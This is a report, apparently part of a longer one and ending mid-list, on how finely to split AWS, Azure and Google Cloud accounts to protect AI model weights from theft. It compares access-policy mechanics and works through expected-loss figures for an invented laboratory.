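# How finely to split the cloud accounts that hold AI model weights

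## Cloud accounts, credentials and blast radius

Many developers of large AI models rent the computers they train on from a public cloud, usually Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. On all three, customers keep their machines and files in accounts, the basic containers for resources and the permissions that govern them. A customer can have one account or several hundred, so a developer has to decide how many to use and how to divide its work among them. It could separate research from production, give each team, model or training run its own account, or isolate only the files that hold the trained models.

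How finely to split the accounts matters mainly for theft. An intruder who steals one password or takes over one program gets access to everything that identity can reach, and account boundaries help limit this. A finer split also costs money, uses computing capacity and takes up the time of researchers who have to work across accounts. How much protection it gives depends on the details of how accounts work, which differ among the three providers more than their similar terms suggest.

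### Weights and checkpoints

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes them as the values on the connections between the nodes of a neural network. A large model has billions of weights or more, and a fairly short program can run the model by combining them in the right order.

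*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, examines how to protect model weights from theft. Producing weights takes computing power, collected and processed data, and improvements in algorithms, and anyone who copies them skips all of that. VentureBeat reports RAND's estimate that an attacker could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Training a large model can take months, and machines fail along the way, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the current weights, and restarts from the latest one after a failure. Each checkpoint is a complete model that a thief could run with suitable hardware and the program mentioned above. Early checkpoints perform poorly, but those from the last days of training are nearly as good as the finished model. A checkpoint is usually spread over many files, and the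 thief needs all of them. The damage from leaked customer records grows roughly with the number copied, whereas a single complete copy of the weights gives a thief the whole model, and a second copy adds nothing to the loss. A laboratory that wants to protect a model therefore has to protect every late checkpoint of it, including those in a training run's working storage or in a folder that an evaluation team made last month and forgot.

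### What an account separates

AWS's *SRA building blocks*, part of its guidance on security design, describes an account as a boundary for security, access and billing. We can treat this as four boundaries, one each for identities, permissions, quotas and bills.

A person or program acts in the cloud through an identity, and proves that identity with a credential, which may be a password, key, token or open session. Often the identity is a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to act in an account. On AWS, each user and role belongs to one account. On Google Cloud, the identities that programs use belong to a project, while staff identities belong to the organization, according to Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies*. On Azure, an administrator can give a role to any identity in the tenant, the customer's company-wide directory, as Journey of the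 Geek's *Azure Authorization* explains. So on Google Cloud and Azure, opening a new account does not separate one researcher's login from another's.

A new identity on AWS has no permissions until someone grants them. AWS applies quotas, which are limits on how much of a resource a customer may use, to each account separately, and it allocates costs by account by default. Tenable's *Deconstructing Azure Access Management Using RBAC* describes the main purpose of an Azure subscription as grouping resources under one billing model.

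AWS calls the container an "account", Microsoft calls it a "subscription", and Google calls it a "project". Below, "account" means any of the three unless the difference matters. AWS documentation now also describes AWS "projects", which are in limited release and each wrap a single AWS account.

An organization groups a customer's accounts and can apply rules to all of them. A guardrail policy is an organization-level rule that limits what any role in those accounts can do.

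### How AWS decides a request to read a file

When a researcher's program requests a checkpoint from an S3 bucket (a storage container in Amazon's cloud), two kinds of policy can allow the request. An identity-based policy is attached to the researcher's role and lists what the role may do. A resource-based policy is attached to the bucket and lists who may use it.

According to AWS (2025), every request is denied by default. AWS first checks all the policies that apply for an explicit Deny, and a single one is enough to refuse the request. It then checks that the guardrail policies allow the action, and finally looks for a policy that grants it.

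If the role and the bucket are in the same account, a grant in either the role's policy or the bucket's policy is normally enough. AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies* gives the example of a user, Zhang, who has no identity-based policy but has full access to a resource because the resource's policy allows it. The reverse case is more worrying for a laboratory. An administrator can use one asterisk to let a research role read all buckets, and the role can then read every bucket in the account that no Deny statement protects. The owner of the bucket with the frontier weights doesn't have to agree, and may not know.

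The two exceptions are the policies that control who may take on a role and, more usefully here, the policies on encryption keys. A key's policy must itself allow any identity that uses the key. A laboratory can therefore add a second lock inside a single account by encrypting its weights with its own key, provided the key policy names the few roles entitled to use it and doesn't leave the decision to the account's identity policies. An explicit Deny on the bucket for everyone outside a short list has a similar effect. But someone has to write these rules and keep their exceptions correct, and anyone in the account who can edit the rules can remove them.

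The default changes when an identity in one account requests a resource in another. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes two evaluations, one in the identity's account and one in the resource's, and AWS allows the request only if both return Allow. In the worked example, a developer named Carlos has a role in one account and wants to save a file to a bucket in another. His first attempt, to a bucket for logs, fails because his role's policy forbids it. It would have failed anyway, because the log bucket has no policy that lets him in. His second attempt, to the production bucket, succeeds because his role's policy and the bucket's policy both allow it. These detailed pages come from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, but AWS gives the same pair of rules more briefly on its main site.

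Access from the research account to the weights requires permission from both accounts, but a wildcard (*) in the research role's policy also covers buckets in other accounts. If researchers have broad permissions, the research account has therefore already granted its half, and only the weights account's permission still restricts access. The people who run the weights account control that permission, so a careless grant in the research account can't expose the weights by itself.

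A trust link is a permission that lets an identity in one account act in another. On AWS, this usually means a role in the second account with a trust policy that names who may take it on. Both accounts must allow an identity from the first account to take on the role. The identity then receives temporary credentials and counts as an identity of the second account, so its later requests are same-account requests and need only one grant. A trust policy can also name a whole account instead of a single role, which lets the first account's administrators decide which of their people may take on the role. If the policy names the whole research account, an intruder who controls permissions there can grant the first approval, and the trust policy already provides the second.

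Guardrail policies work on top of all this, and on AWS they never grant anything. There are two kinds:

- Service control policies cap what the identities of an account may do, including the account's root user, who otherwise has full access. As AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* notes, they have no effect on outsiders whom a bucket policy lets in.
- Resource control policies cap what anyone may do to the resources of an account, outsiders included. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists S3 and the key management service among those covered, though not the keys that AWS manages on the customer's behalf.

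A laboratory could use the second kind to block all but two or three named roles from reading the weights bucket, whatever the bucket's own policy allows. Neither kind restricts service-linked roles, which AWS's services use to act for the customer. Neither applies in the management account, from which the customer runs the organization, so that account is a bad place to keep weights.

### Google Cloud and Azure

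In Google Cloud, a role granted on a resource also applies to everything below it, so a role on the organization applies in every folder and project, and a role on a project applies to everything in that project. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* gives the example of Nur, a data specialist whose storage administrator role on a project allows Nur to read, add and delete any file in any bucket there. The effective policy is the union of the grants at every level, so a stricter list of readers on one bucket doesn't remove Nur's inherited access. An administrator needs a deny policy to override it. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* explains that a deny policy on the organization applies to every project below, even if a project has more permissive rules.

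By default, every identity is eligible to access any Google Cloud resource in any project, so one grant is enough to give it access, without a second grant on the identity's side. A laboratory can limit this with a principal access boundary policy, which lists the projects, folders or organizations whose resources a set of identities is eligible to access. Google Cloud's *Policy types* suggests thinking of the access decision as three stages, with these boundaries first, then deny policies, then grants.

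The boundary partly replaces AWS's two-sided rule, but it blocks only the permissions that its version covers, so a laboratory has to check that reading stored files is among them. An identity with no boundary is eligible to access everything, and an identity with several boundaries is eligible to access the weights project if any of them includes it.

Azure resembles Google Cloud in this respect. A role assignment gives an identity a set of permissions at a scope. Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* lists four scopes: management group (a group of subscriptions), subscription, resource group, and single resource. Lower levels inherit role assignments from higher ones. When a researcher requests a file, Azure collects the role and deny assignments that apply to that resource. If a deny assignment applies to the request, Azure blocks it. Otherwise, Azure checks whether any role the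 researcher holds, directly or through a group, includes the action. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, permission to read the data in a storage account is separate from permission to manage the account, and permissions from several assignments add up.

That separation between managing and reading offers less protection than it appears to if the manager can also assign roles. Journey of the Geek notes that, by default, an identity with the right to assign roles can give any role to itself or anyone else in the tenant, at its own scope and every scope below. An administrator with this right over a management group could therefore get read access to weights in any subscription under it.

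### What a split gives by default

| | AWS account | Google Cloud project | Azure subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where staff identities live | In an account, as users or roles | In the organization | In the tenant |
| Grants needed to read a file inside the account | Usually one, on the identity or the bucket | One, at any level from the bucket up | One, at any level from the resource up |
| Grants needed to read a file from another account | One on each side | One | One |
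| Can a grant made above the account reach into it? | No, guardrail policies only limit | Yes, from a folder or the organization | Yes, from a management group |

On all three providers, a role that covers the research account doesn't give access to a separate weights account just because both have the same owner. This is the basic protection that splitting accounts provides. AWS claims that moving sensitive data into its own account can "drastically reduce" the ways to attack it. This is plausible, but AWS sells the service and gives no measurement to support the claim.

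The effect of an over-generous grant depends on the provider. On AWS, such a grant in the research account gives no access to the weights account unless the weights account has allowed it. On Google Cloud and Azure, the dangerous mistake is a grant made one level too high, because every account below that level inherits it. Yet granting roles at a higher level is the obvious way to manage a dozen accounts. Google advises granting a role on the folder when a person or group needs it in several projects, and Microsoft's *Azure management groups now in general availability* advertised the same convenience, one assignment for many subscriptions. A laboratory that put its weights project in the same folder as its research projects and then followed this advice would get very little from separating them.

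By default, the same number of accounts probably gives somewhat less protection on Google Cloud and Azure. The customer can close most of the gap by putting the weights in a separate folder or management group, granting no research roles above it, and letting only a few people grant access from higher levels.

None of these rules covers a credential that several accounts accept. If a researcher can legitimately enter both accounts, anyone who steals the researcher's session can enter them too.

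### Blast radius

Security engineers call the reach of a break-in its blast radius. The term is often loose, so it needs a definition that allows counting. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, who work at the Finnish financial group OP Pohjola, provide a convenient one. They give each service *v* a weight *w(v)* for the harm its loss would do (nothing to do with model weights). The impact of compromising *x* is then the sum over everything an intruder can reach from there:

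BR(*x*) = Σ *w(v)*, over every *v* reachable from *x*

The rest of this report uses blast radius in this sense, but applies it to stored models and other assets instead of services. An identity that can reach a single late checkpoint of the best model has a much larger blast radius than one that can reach a thousand scratch files but no weights.

The chance that the compromise happens is a different quantity, *p(x)*. Staff training, hardware login keys and quicker patching lower *p*. Splitting accounts lowers BR and mostly doesn't change *p*. Taipale and Lainio multiply the two and add up the products to get the score that their method minimizes. They also call that score a blast radius, which can be confusing. It is better to keep *p* and BR separate here, because estimates of *p* are weak, while a laboratory can work out what a credential reaches from its own policies. Their model also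 takes the probabilities as given and leaves out compromised software suppliers and any movement between systems that doesn't use credentials. A reach computed from credentials alone is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could reach.

Parisel (2025), in *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces*, defines blast radius differently, as how far apart an identity's data permissions lie in the customer's hierarchy. For two permissions to read, the score is 1/2^(2d+1), where *d* is the depth of the lowest level that contains both, and the top of the tenant has depth 0. The score doubles if the identity can both read and write. A credential that reads two test subscriptions in unrelated branches, which meet only at the top, scores 1/2. A credential that reads only one subscription two levels down scores 1/32, even if that subscription holds the frontier weights. The measure is good for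 finding identities that span production and testing, but it ignores the value of the data, so it ranks these two credentials in the wrong order for deciding where to put the weights.

### An invented laboratory

No developer publishes its account structure in enough detail to use in the calculations, so this report uses an invented laboratory as the cloud customer. Every figure for the laboratory is an assumption.

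The laboratory employs 200 researchers in ten teams of 20. It has three environments (research, evaluation and production), each a stage of work with its own systems. It keeps eight models, including an unreleased frontier model well ahead of the other seven. It starts 160 training runs a year and has 40 active at any time, so an average run lasts three months (40 ÷ 160 = 0.25 years).

We assume the frontier model is worth 100 points and each of the others 10, for a total of 170. A model counts once, however many of its checkpoints an intruder copies. The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, and a laboratory whose older models are already public would set it much higher.

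If everything sits in one account and every researcher's role can read every bucket, each of the 200 credentials has a blast radius of 170 points. If all checkpoints of the frontier model, including those from active runs, are moved to an account that no researcher's role can enter, the blast radius of each credential falls to 70 points.

For illustration, this example also assumes that each credential has a 1% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, both before and after the move. The expected loss falls from about 147 points a year to about 61. Multiplying and adding, as in Taipale and Lainio's score, would give 200 × 0.01 × 170 = 340 points for the single account, twice what the laboratory owns, because it counts the same eight models again for every credential. They present the sum as an upper bound that is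 close only when the probabilities are small. It is not close here because 200 credentials give access to the same account, which makes the combined probability large.

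## The case for a few large accounts, one for each environment

A common way to divide accounts is by stage of work. The invented laboratory would have one account each for research, evaluation and production. Its 200 researchers and 40 active training runs would share the research account, where permissions would control who can read which model. In *Best practices for a multi-account environment*, AWS recommends keeping production apart from testing and development, and grouping accounts by purpose instead of by the company's reporting lines.

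The main reason to stop at three accounts is to share GPUs, the scarce processors that do most of the computation in training. When GPUs are in a single account, any run can use whichever ones are idle.

A few large accounts are also simpler to monitor. Writing about ProGlove, a company that gives each of its customers a separate account, AWS said that "In a shared-account model, you monitor a single set of quotas", whereas quotas spread over many accounts are harder to predict (quoted in sysdesign-wiki, *6,000 AWS accounts, three people, one platform*, 2026). Security logs and lists of roles are also easier to monitor when there are fewer accounts.

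A laboratory with few accounts also needs few trust links, which let one account admit identities from another. There are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links among *n* accounts, or 6 for three accounts and 90 for ten. The three-account laboratory probably needs only two of its six, one for evaluators to read checkpoints in the research account and one to pass finished models to production, and someone can check both by hand.

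Teams can also collaborate with less paperwork. A researcher who wants another team's dataset usually needs one new permission, because both teams work in the same account. When one team hands a project to another, nobody has to move its files.

### Dividing an account from within

The case for large accounts depends on being able to separate people's access within each one. AWS offers three main tools for that: permissions based on tags, limits on the roles that teams create, and policies on individual buckets.

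A tag is a label with a key and a value, such as "project: Heart". An administrator can attach tags to roles and resources, and write a policy that allows access when their tags match. AWS calls this attribute-based access control (ABAC). Its guide *Define permissions based on attributes with ABAC authorization* gives the example of three projects, Heart, Star and Lightning, that share a single policy. When a developer creates a machine with the Heart tag, everyone on the Heart project can use it immediately. Under ordinary role-based permissions, an administrator would first have to add the machine to the project's policy. Tags could save a lot of policy editing at a laboratory that starts 160 training runs a year. AWS's *ABAC for individual resources* describes them as a way to give several teams in one account access to different resources.

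AWS extended the method to ordinary S3 buckets in 2025 (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control*). The feature is off by default, so the laboratory has to turn it on for each bucket (AWS, *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets*). After that, anyone who can change a bucket's tags can change who can read it.

Forgotten tags are another problem. A policy that denies access to buckets tagged "frontier" does not cover a new bucket of frontier checkpoints that nobody tagged. A policy that allows access only to buckets with a certain tag avoids this problem, because it gives no access to untagged buckets. A laboratory can also reduce the risk with a guardrail policy that requires tags when someone creates a bucket, which AWS describes in *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*.

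Support across AWS's other services has been patchy. ramimac.me's *The state of ABAC on AWS (in 2024)* (2024) found that about 58% of the permissions for creating resources let a customer both tag the new resource and restrict which tags people use, up from about 43% in 2020. It also noted that customers couldn't limit the tagging of encryption keys to when the keys are created, and concluded that the method was hard to recommend broadly. The 2025 feature fills the gap for buckets, but a laboratory that wants to protect its encryption keys by tag should check what AWS supports now.

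Google Cloud also lets administrators grant or deny roles by tag, and resources inherit tags from their project, folder and organization. Google Cloud's *Tags and conditional access* warns that if someone deletes a tag and later reuses its name for a different purpose, conditions that refer to the name will apply to the new tag and may let in the wrong people. Conditions that use the tag's permanent ID avoid this.

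Teams often need to create roles for their own programs, but a person who can do this freely could attach an administrator policy to a role and get full access to the account, as AWS explains in *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries*. An administrator can guard against this by requiring every role a team creates to carry a particular permissions boundary, which limits what the role's own policies can grant it.

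AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* shows the same mechanism with users. María, an administrator, lets Zhang create users, but only with a boundary that denies access to a bucket of logs. When Zhang forgets to attach the boundary, AWS rejects the request, and when he tries again with the boundary attached, it creates the user.

The laboratory could write a similar boundary for its frontier checkpoints, but it should explicitly deny access to the bucket. If the boundary only omits the bucket from what it allows, a bucket policy in the same account can still grant access to a named user or role session.

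On Azure, the equivalent control is a condition that limits which roles an administrator can assign and to whom. Microsoft's *Delegate Azure access management to others* gives the example of Dara, who can assign only two backup roles, and only to the marketing and sales groups. Google Cloud's *Generosity Under Conditions* describes similar limits on which roles a person may grant.

### A bucket that 20 researchers may read

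Suppose the invented laboratory keeps all the frontier model's checkpoints, including those from active runs, in one bucket in the research account, and one team of 20 people needs to read them. An administrator creates a role called frontier-reader, gives it permission to list and read the bucket's files, and allows those 20 people to use it.

This doesn't yet keep out the other 180, whose roles may have permission to read every bucket in the account. So the administrator adds a policy to the bucket, following the pattern in AWS's *How to restrict Amazon S3 bucket access to a specific IAM role* (2016). The policy denies every S3 action on the bucket to every identity except a short list of roles.

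The Deny statement blocks the 180, even those whose roles have full S3 permissions. It doesn't apply to any of the 20 who have assumed the frontier-reader role, and that role's own policy grants them access.

The short list must also include the training job's role, because the job has to save its checkpoints. Anyone who can start a job under that role could make the job read the weights, so the laboratory has to limit that right to the same 20 people. The list also needs a maintenance role that can correct the policy. AWS warns that writing the exception with the NotPrincipal element locks out every role that has a permissions boundary, even if the policy names that role as an exception. It recommends a condition on the role's identifier instead.

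With this policy in place, 180 credentials have a blast radius of 70 points and 20 have a blast radius of 170. At the same 1% yearly chance of theft per credential, the chance that a thief gets at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, and the expected loss is

0.87 × 70 + 0.18 × 100 ≈ 79 points a year,

compared with 147 when all 200 researchers can read everything.

Moving the bucket to a separate account with the same 20 readers would also give 79 points, because a thief with a reader's session could get in either way. The 61 points in the earlier example came from shutting out every researcher, which the laboratory could also do with a bucket policy. As long as the permissions are correct, the result depends on how many people can read the bucket, regardless of the number of accounts. This is probably the best argument for a large account.

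The calculation leaves out the people who can change the rules. An administrator who can edit frontier-reader can add themselves to the people allowed to assume it. According to AWS's *put bucket policy*, the account's root user can always replace the bucket policy, even if that policy explicitly forbids it. If the organization has turned on AWS's central management of root access, its central administrators can also open a privileged session and delete a bucket policy that locks everyone out, which AWS provides as a remedy for mistakes.

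### AWS's decision flow

AWS has published a short procedure for choosing between a large account, which holds many workloads, and a "micro-account", which holds one. A workload here means an application and the resources that it uses. The procedure assumes that the customer has already separated development, staging and production, so it starts roughly where the three-account laboratory stands. AWS asks the owner of a new workload to consider three things in order:

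1. Who operates it. If a central team runs the infrastructure for everyone, the workload can go into an account that the team already manages. If the people who build the workload also run it, they should have dedicated accounts.
2. Whether it needs a smaller blast radius. The owner should consider what would happen if an intruder came in through another application in the same account. If the harm would be too great, the workload needs a new account, even if the central team will run it.
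3. Whether it would compete with other workloads for quota. If so, a separate account may be necessary.

A workload that passes all three tests can share an existing account.

We can assume that one platform team runs the invented laboratory's training systems, since 200 researchers are unlikely to want to run their own. Ordinary experiments then pass the first two tests. They do compete for quota, which is a reason to split under the third test. But training runs are meant to compete for a shared pool of GPUs, because sharing keeps the GPUs busy, and the laboratory can use a job scheduler to decide which runs go first. The third test seems better suited to web applications, where one busy service can accidentally use up quota that another needs, than to research.

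The frontier checkpoints fail the second test. They account for 100 of the laboratory's 170 points, and any of the programs that 200 researchers run beside them could let an intruder in.

AWS suggests large accounts under a central team as a way to avoid a proliferation of micro-accounts, but it also warns customers not to create "huge" accounts, because of the larger blast radius. It doesn't say how large is too large. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* gives a more useful test, the sensitivity of the data. It lists putting unrelated workloads with different levels of sensitivity into one account as a common mistake, and rates the risk of not separating workloads as "High". The laboratory's experiments and its frontier model differ greatly in sensitivity, even if they count as related workloads.

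### One over-broad role

The main objection to a large account is that the security of everything in it depends on permissions being set correctly. One role with too much access, or one stolen administrator's credential, can expose everything in the account.

The security company Sysdig described an attack in which an intruder found a credential in a public bucket, gained administrator rights in the victim's AWS account within ten minutes, and used 19 identities there. The trade publication Techzine reported that the intruder gained those rights through a small program that ran under a role with extensive permissions. Such roles seem to be fairly common. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) says that at 18% of organizations, AWS's AI services can take on roles with seriously excessive permissions, though Tenable sells tools for finding such roles.

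Defenders of large accounts reply that every split needs careful permissions. AWS agrees that least privilege, giving each identity only the access it needs, is "mandatory" in both large accounts and micro-accounts. It suggests regularly exporting a record of which services each role has used, so that teams can remove unused permissions. A laboratory with 50 accounts and careless permissions may well be worse off than one with three accounts and a good access team.

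But AWS also says that micro-accounts reduce the impact when least privilege is missing, so the reply answers only part of the objection. The invented laboratory shows how much is at stake. Let *q* be the probability that the research account contains a mistake that lets any researcher's role become an administrator. If it does, any stolen researcher credential opens everything and the expected loss goes back to 147 points. If it doesn't, the loss stays at 79. The expected loss is therefore

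79(1 − *q*) + 147*q* = 79 + 68*q*.

If *q* is one in four, which is a guess, this comes to 96 points. A separate account for the weights would keep the figure close to 79, provided the 20 readers sign in with identities that the research account's administrators can't control. If the readers' roles are in the research account, an intruder who becomes an administrator there can assume one of them.

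### What separating research from production protects

Splitting accounts by environment lets a laboratory apply strict rules in production and loose ones in research. Researchers can install unfamiliar software and run half-finished code without putting customers' data or the public service at risk. An attacker who steals a research session or breaks into the public service doesn't automatically get into the other environment.

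This arrangement suits most companies because their valuable data is in production. AWS says that sandbox accounts, which are for experimenting freely, have no access to internal data, and that development accounts typically have only limited access to enterprise services. But an AI laboratory's most valuable asset, its frontier model, spends months in research before release, and researchers need to work on it during that time.

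If the laboratory moves its seven other models into production and removes every copy from research, each researcher's credential reaches 100 points instead of 170, and the expected loss falls from 147 to about 87. All of the remaining loss comes from the frontier model, which the split doesn't protect. If the laboratory also adds the bucket policy, and nobody makes a mistake with it, the loss falls to about 18. It is optimistic to assume that every copy of the older models can leave research, because researchers usually want to compare new models with them.

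Releasing the frontier model doesn't end its exposure in the research account, because the laboratory puts a copy in production and the late checkpoints stay in research until someone deletes them. A separate evaluation account can add to the exposure if evaluators copy a checkpoint into it instead of reading the files where they are.

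## The case for an account per team, per model or per training run

Splitting by environment leaves the frontier model in the same research account as every experiment. A laboratory can go further and give each team, each model or each training run its own account. For the invented laboratory, the three splits give these numbers:

| Split | Accounts | Likely owner | Life of an account |
|---|---|---|---|
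| Per team | 30 (10 teams × 3 environments) | The team | Until the next reorganization |
| Per model | 24 (8 models × 3 environments) | Whoever is responsible for the model | Until the laboratory retires the model, often years |
| Per run | 40 live at a time, 160 new ones a year | The platform team, which lends them to researchers | About three months |

The run accounts serve only research, so the laboratory would still need an evaluation account and a production account beside them.

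AI developers publish little about how they divide their cloud accounts, and it is unclear whether any of them has a separate account for each team, model or training run. The closest public examples come from biomedical research, universities and software testing.

### An account per team

The best argument for team accounts is clear ownership. AWS wants every account to have an owner who can decide on access and limits and who deals with security problems, costs and outages. It warns of "gray boundaries", where something goes wrong and nobody is the contact for it. A forgotten bucket of checkpoints can easily end up with no contact in an account that 200 people share, but if the bucket is in a team's own account, that team is responsible for it.

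In a workshop for new customers, AWS recommends separate development accounts for teams. The customer can then see each team's spending on the bill without tagging resources, and doesn't need complicated permissions to stop teams from accidentally damaging each other's systems. AWS says elsewhere that separate accounts also let business units run their own processes, and that a customer who buys another company can bring its accounts in intact.

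A team can own an account without controlling who has access to it. AWS recommends that a central team manage permissions even when other teams run their own systems. This seems wise for an AI laboratory, because a team with a deadline has an incentive to grant access too freely.

Team accounts can also reduce the expected loss from theft. Suppose one team's account holds the frontier model, seven other teams hold one older model each, and nobody can read another team's models. Each model then has 20 readers. With the same 1% yearly chance of theft per credential, the expected loss is

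0.182 × 170 ≈ 31 points a year,

compared with 147 for the single open account. Careful policies on eight buckets in one account would give the same figure, but team accounts limit the damage from an over-broad role. A thief who uses one to become an administrator gets only that team's model, which the role could probably read anyway.

The trouble is that several teams usually work on the most valuable model. One team may train it on general text, a second may teach it to follow instructions, and a third may test it for dangerous behavior. If all three need to read the weights, the frontier model has 60 readers and the expected loss rises to

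0.453 × 100 + 0.182 × 70 ≈ 58 points a year.

The second and third teams may also find it easier to keep their own copies than to read the files across accounts. If they do so, three accounts hold the frontier model, and the split no longer provides the clear ownership that justified it.

Teams also change, so AWS tells customers to tie small accounts to products rather than teams. In its example, Team A builds product A in its own accounts and later adds product B to them. Product B grows quickly and needs a dedicated team, but the two products now share permissions and resources, so someone has to move product B to Team B's accounts. If product B had started in its own accounts, managed by Team A, the handover would only have required giving Team B access and removing Team A's.

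For an AI laboratory, the product is a model. The team that trained an older model might start the frontier model in the same account. If the laboratory later forms a new team for the frontier model, someone has to copy its checkpoints to a new account, correct every policy that refers to the old location, and find and delete the old copies.

AWS isn't entirely consistent about this. Its general guidance says customers can allocate accounts to teams, workloads or products, and the workshop recommends team accounts for customers at an early stage. These recommendations are compatible with the rest of its advice if team accounts hold only development work and anything that will outlive the team goes elsewhere. A laboratory could reasonably give teams accounts for experiments and scratch files but keep the frontier model out of them.

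The ownership argument is also weaker when a platform team runs the training systems for everyone, as we assumed for the invented laboratory. AWS notes that a handover then only requires giving the new team access to the code and development environments, without moving anything between accounts.

### An account per model

Giving each model its own account separates the asset that the laboratory wants to protect, in line with AWS's advice to isolate sensitive data. Someone who gets into only one model's account can take only that model. The laboratory can set strict guardrail policies on the frontier model's account and looser ones on older models' accounts. When the team responsible for a model changes, the handover takes the two steps in AWS's example.

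The Broad Institute, an American biomedical research center, made a similar choice for Terra, its platform for analyzing research data on Google Cloud. Terra's users work in workspaces, and several workspaces used to share one Google Cloud project. Kaneria announced in *Moving to a project-per-workspace model for improved resource management* that each new workspace would get its own project from late September 2021. Terra made the change because it couldn't show detailed spending for each workspace while several shared a project. Its billing guide still describes a separate Google project for every workspace.

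Terra also had to move its existing workspaces. Mullen wrote in *Upcoming changes to workspaces created before September 2021* that there were more than 33,000 of them, and that the institute expected to finish most of the work in three weeks of August 2022. The institute automated the process and kept each bucket's identifier so that existing references to the data would still work. A test on a bucket with a petabyte of data and 400,000 files took about 15 minutes.

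This is encouraging for a laboratory that starts with a few accounts and wants to split them later. But each workspace would be unavailable while it moved. Mullen noted that people rarely opened most of the older workspaces, whereas an AI laboratory would be moving files that training runs were using.

The main weakness of an account per model is that much of the work needs several models at once. Evaluators, for example, compare a new model with older ones. If each of the eight models has its own evaluation account, and each account has to read the other seven models, the laboratory needs 8 × 7 = 56 trust links. Sharing one evaluation account among all eight models would reduce the number of accounts from 24 to 17, but anyone who could read all the models from that account would have a blast radius of 170 points.

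Training can need several models too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of improving a model's answers, the training program usually runs the model alongside a second model that scores those answers. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's training job may not need to read the teacher's weights, because the laboratory can run the teacher in the teacher's own account and send only its outputs to the student's account. This keeps the boundary around the teacher's weights, but someone has to operate the teacher as a service. Researchers who want to study the inside of a model, or change it, still need its weights.

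### Models descended from one checkpoint

An account per model works best when the models are separate, but often they aren't. Fine-tuning takes a copy of an existing model's weights and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A laboratory might fine-tune one checkpoint into a chat assistant, a coding model and a series of experimental versions, and it then has to decide whether to give each one its own account.

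Suppose also that the invented laboratory makes 12 fine-tuned versions of the frontier model a year. If it opens an account for each one in each of the three environments, it adds 36 accounts to the original 24. A fine-tuned version usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, so we can value each one at about 100 points, but a thief who has one version gains little by taking another. The 36 accounts therefore add places where the laboratory can lose the same 100 points, without dividing those points into smaller amounts.

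If *R* different people can read at least one version of the frontier model, the expected loss from the model is

100 × (1 − 0.99^*R*) points a year.

If the same 20 people work on the original and all 12 versions, the expected loss stays at 18 points, however many accounts the laboratory uses. If five new people join for each version, *R* rises to 80 and the expected loss to 55 points. Separate accounts may encourage the laboratory to add people, because giving someone access to only a fine-tuned version sounds safer than it is.

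A laboratory can decide where to put a descendant by asking how much of the parent a thief could get from its files:

| Descendant | What its files contain | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned version | A complete model, usually about as capable as its parent | With the parent, or in an account with equally strict rules |
| Adapter | A small set of extra numbers that needs the parent's weights to work | Can go in a less protected account |
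| Distilled student | A complete but usually smaller and weaker model | In its own account, with rules that fit its own value |

An adapter is a set of additional weights, trained by a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that leaves the parent's weights unchanged. It is easy to store, but any program that runs it must also load the parent's weights. If someone merges the adapter into the parent and saves the result, that file is a complete model and belongs in the first row.

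A separate account for a fully fine-tuned version makes sense if the people working on it shouldn't see the parent model's other checkpoints, training data or code. Sharing the version more widely isn't a good reason for a separate account, because a product team that only needs to use the model can send requests to a service that runs it, without permission to read the weights.

By the same reasoning, if the next frontier model starts from the current one's last checkpoint, its account has to be at least as strict as the current model's from the first day, even before the new training has improved anything.

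### An account per training run

An account per run is attractive because access can end with the run. A researcher who joins a three-month project gets access to one account, which closes when the project ends, so nobody has to remember to remove the researcher from an access list.

This can make a real difference when people change from run to run. Suppose the laboratory does four runs on the frontier model in a year, one after another, with five different people on each. If all 20 people have access for the whole year, the chance of at least one theft is the same 18% as before. If each person has access for only three months, the total exposure falls from 20 person-years to five, and the chance falls to

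1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%.

The expected loss from the frontier model falls from 18 points to 5. This assumes that the risk of theft is constant through the year and that a credential is useless to the thief once the person's access ends.

If the same five people work on all four runs, though, the chance is 5% with or without the split. The laboratory could also get the same reduction in a single account by giving each person permission that expires after three months. The main advantage of a separate account is that closing it cuts off every permission inside it, including any that someone forgot to give an end date.

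Closing the account does much less to protect the model when successive runs start from the same checkpoint or from each other's. Suppose the first run ends with a valuable checkpoint in account 1. The second run has its own account, but its training job must load that whole checkpoint, and every checkpoint it saves to account 2 is also a complete model. By the time the laboratory closes account 1 and cuts off the people on the first run, the people on the second run have access to an equally valuable and probably better model in account 2.

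Runs that happen at the same time have a similar problem. Assume that 10 of the 40 active runs started from the frontier model's checkpoint and that each has five people, with no overlap. Splitting by run gives these runs ten accounts, and a credential for any one of them reaches at least 100 points. With *R* = 50, the expected loss is about 39 points a year, with or without the split. If only 20 of the 50 people need the weights, limiting read access to those 20 would reduce the expected loss to 18 points a year.

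Giving each training run its own account keeps unrelated experiments apart. This works best for small experiments that start from random weights, and most of those produce models that nobody would bother to steal.

The main training run of a new frontier model is an important exception and should probably have its own account. The run may start from random weights, last for months, and produce the laboratory's most valuable checkpoint. Because the laboratory will need that checkpoint long after the run ends, the account is in effect a model account created when the run starts.

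### Creating, emptying and closing a run's account

The invented laboratory would open and close about three run accounts a week. Each account would go through four stages:

1. The platform team creates the account, places it under the right guardrail policies, and uses an automated set-up to add roles, storage and network connections. It gives the training job permission to read the starting checkpoint.
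2. The job saves checkpoints to a bucket in the account, and only the people on the run can enter.
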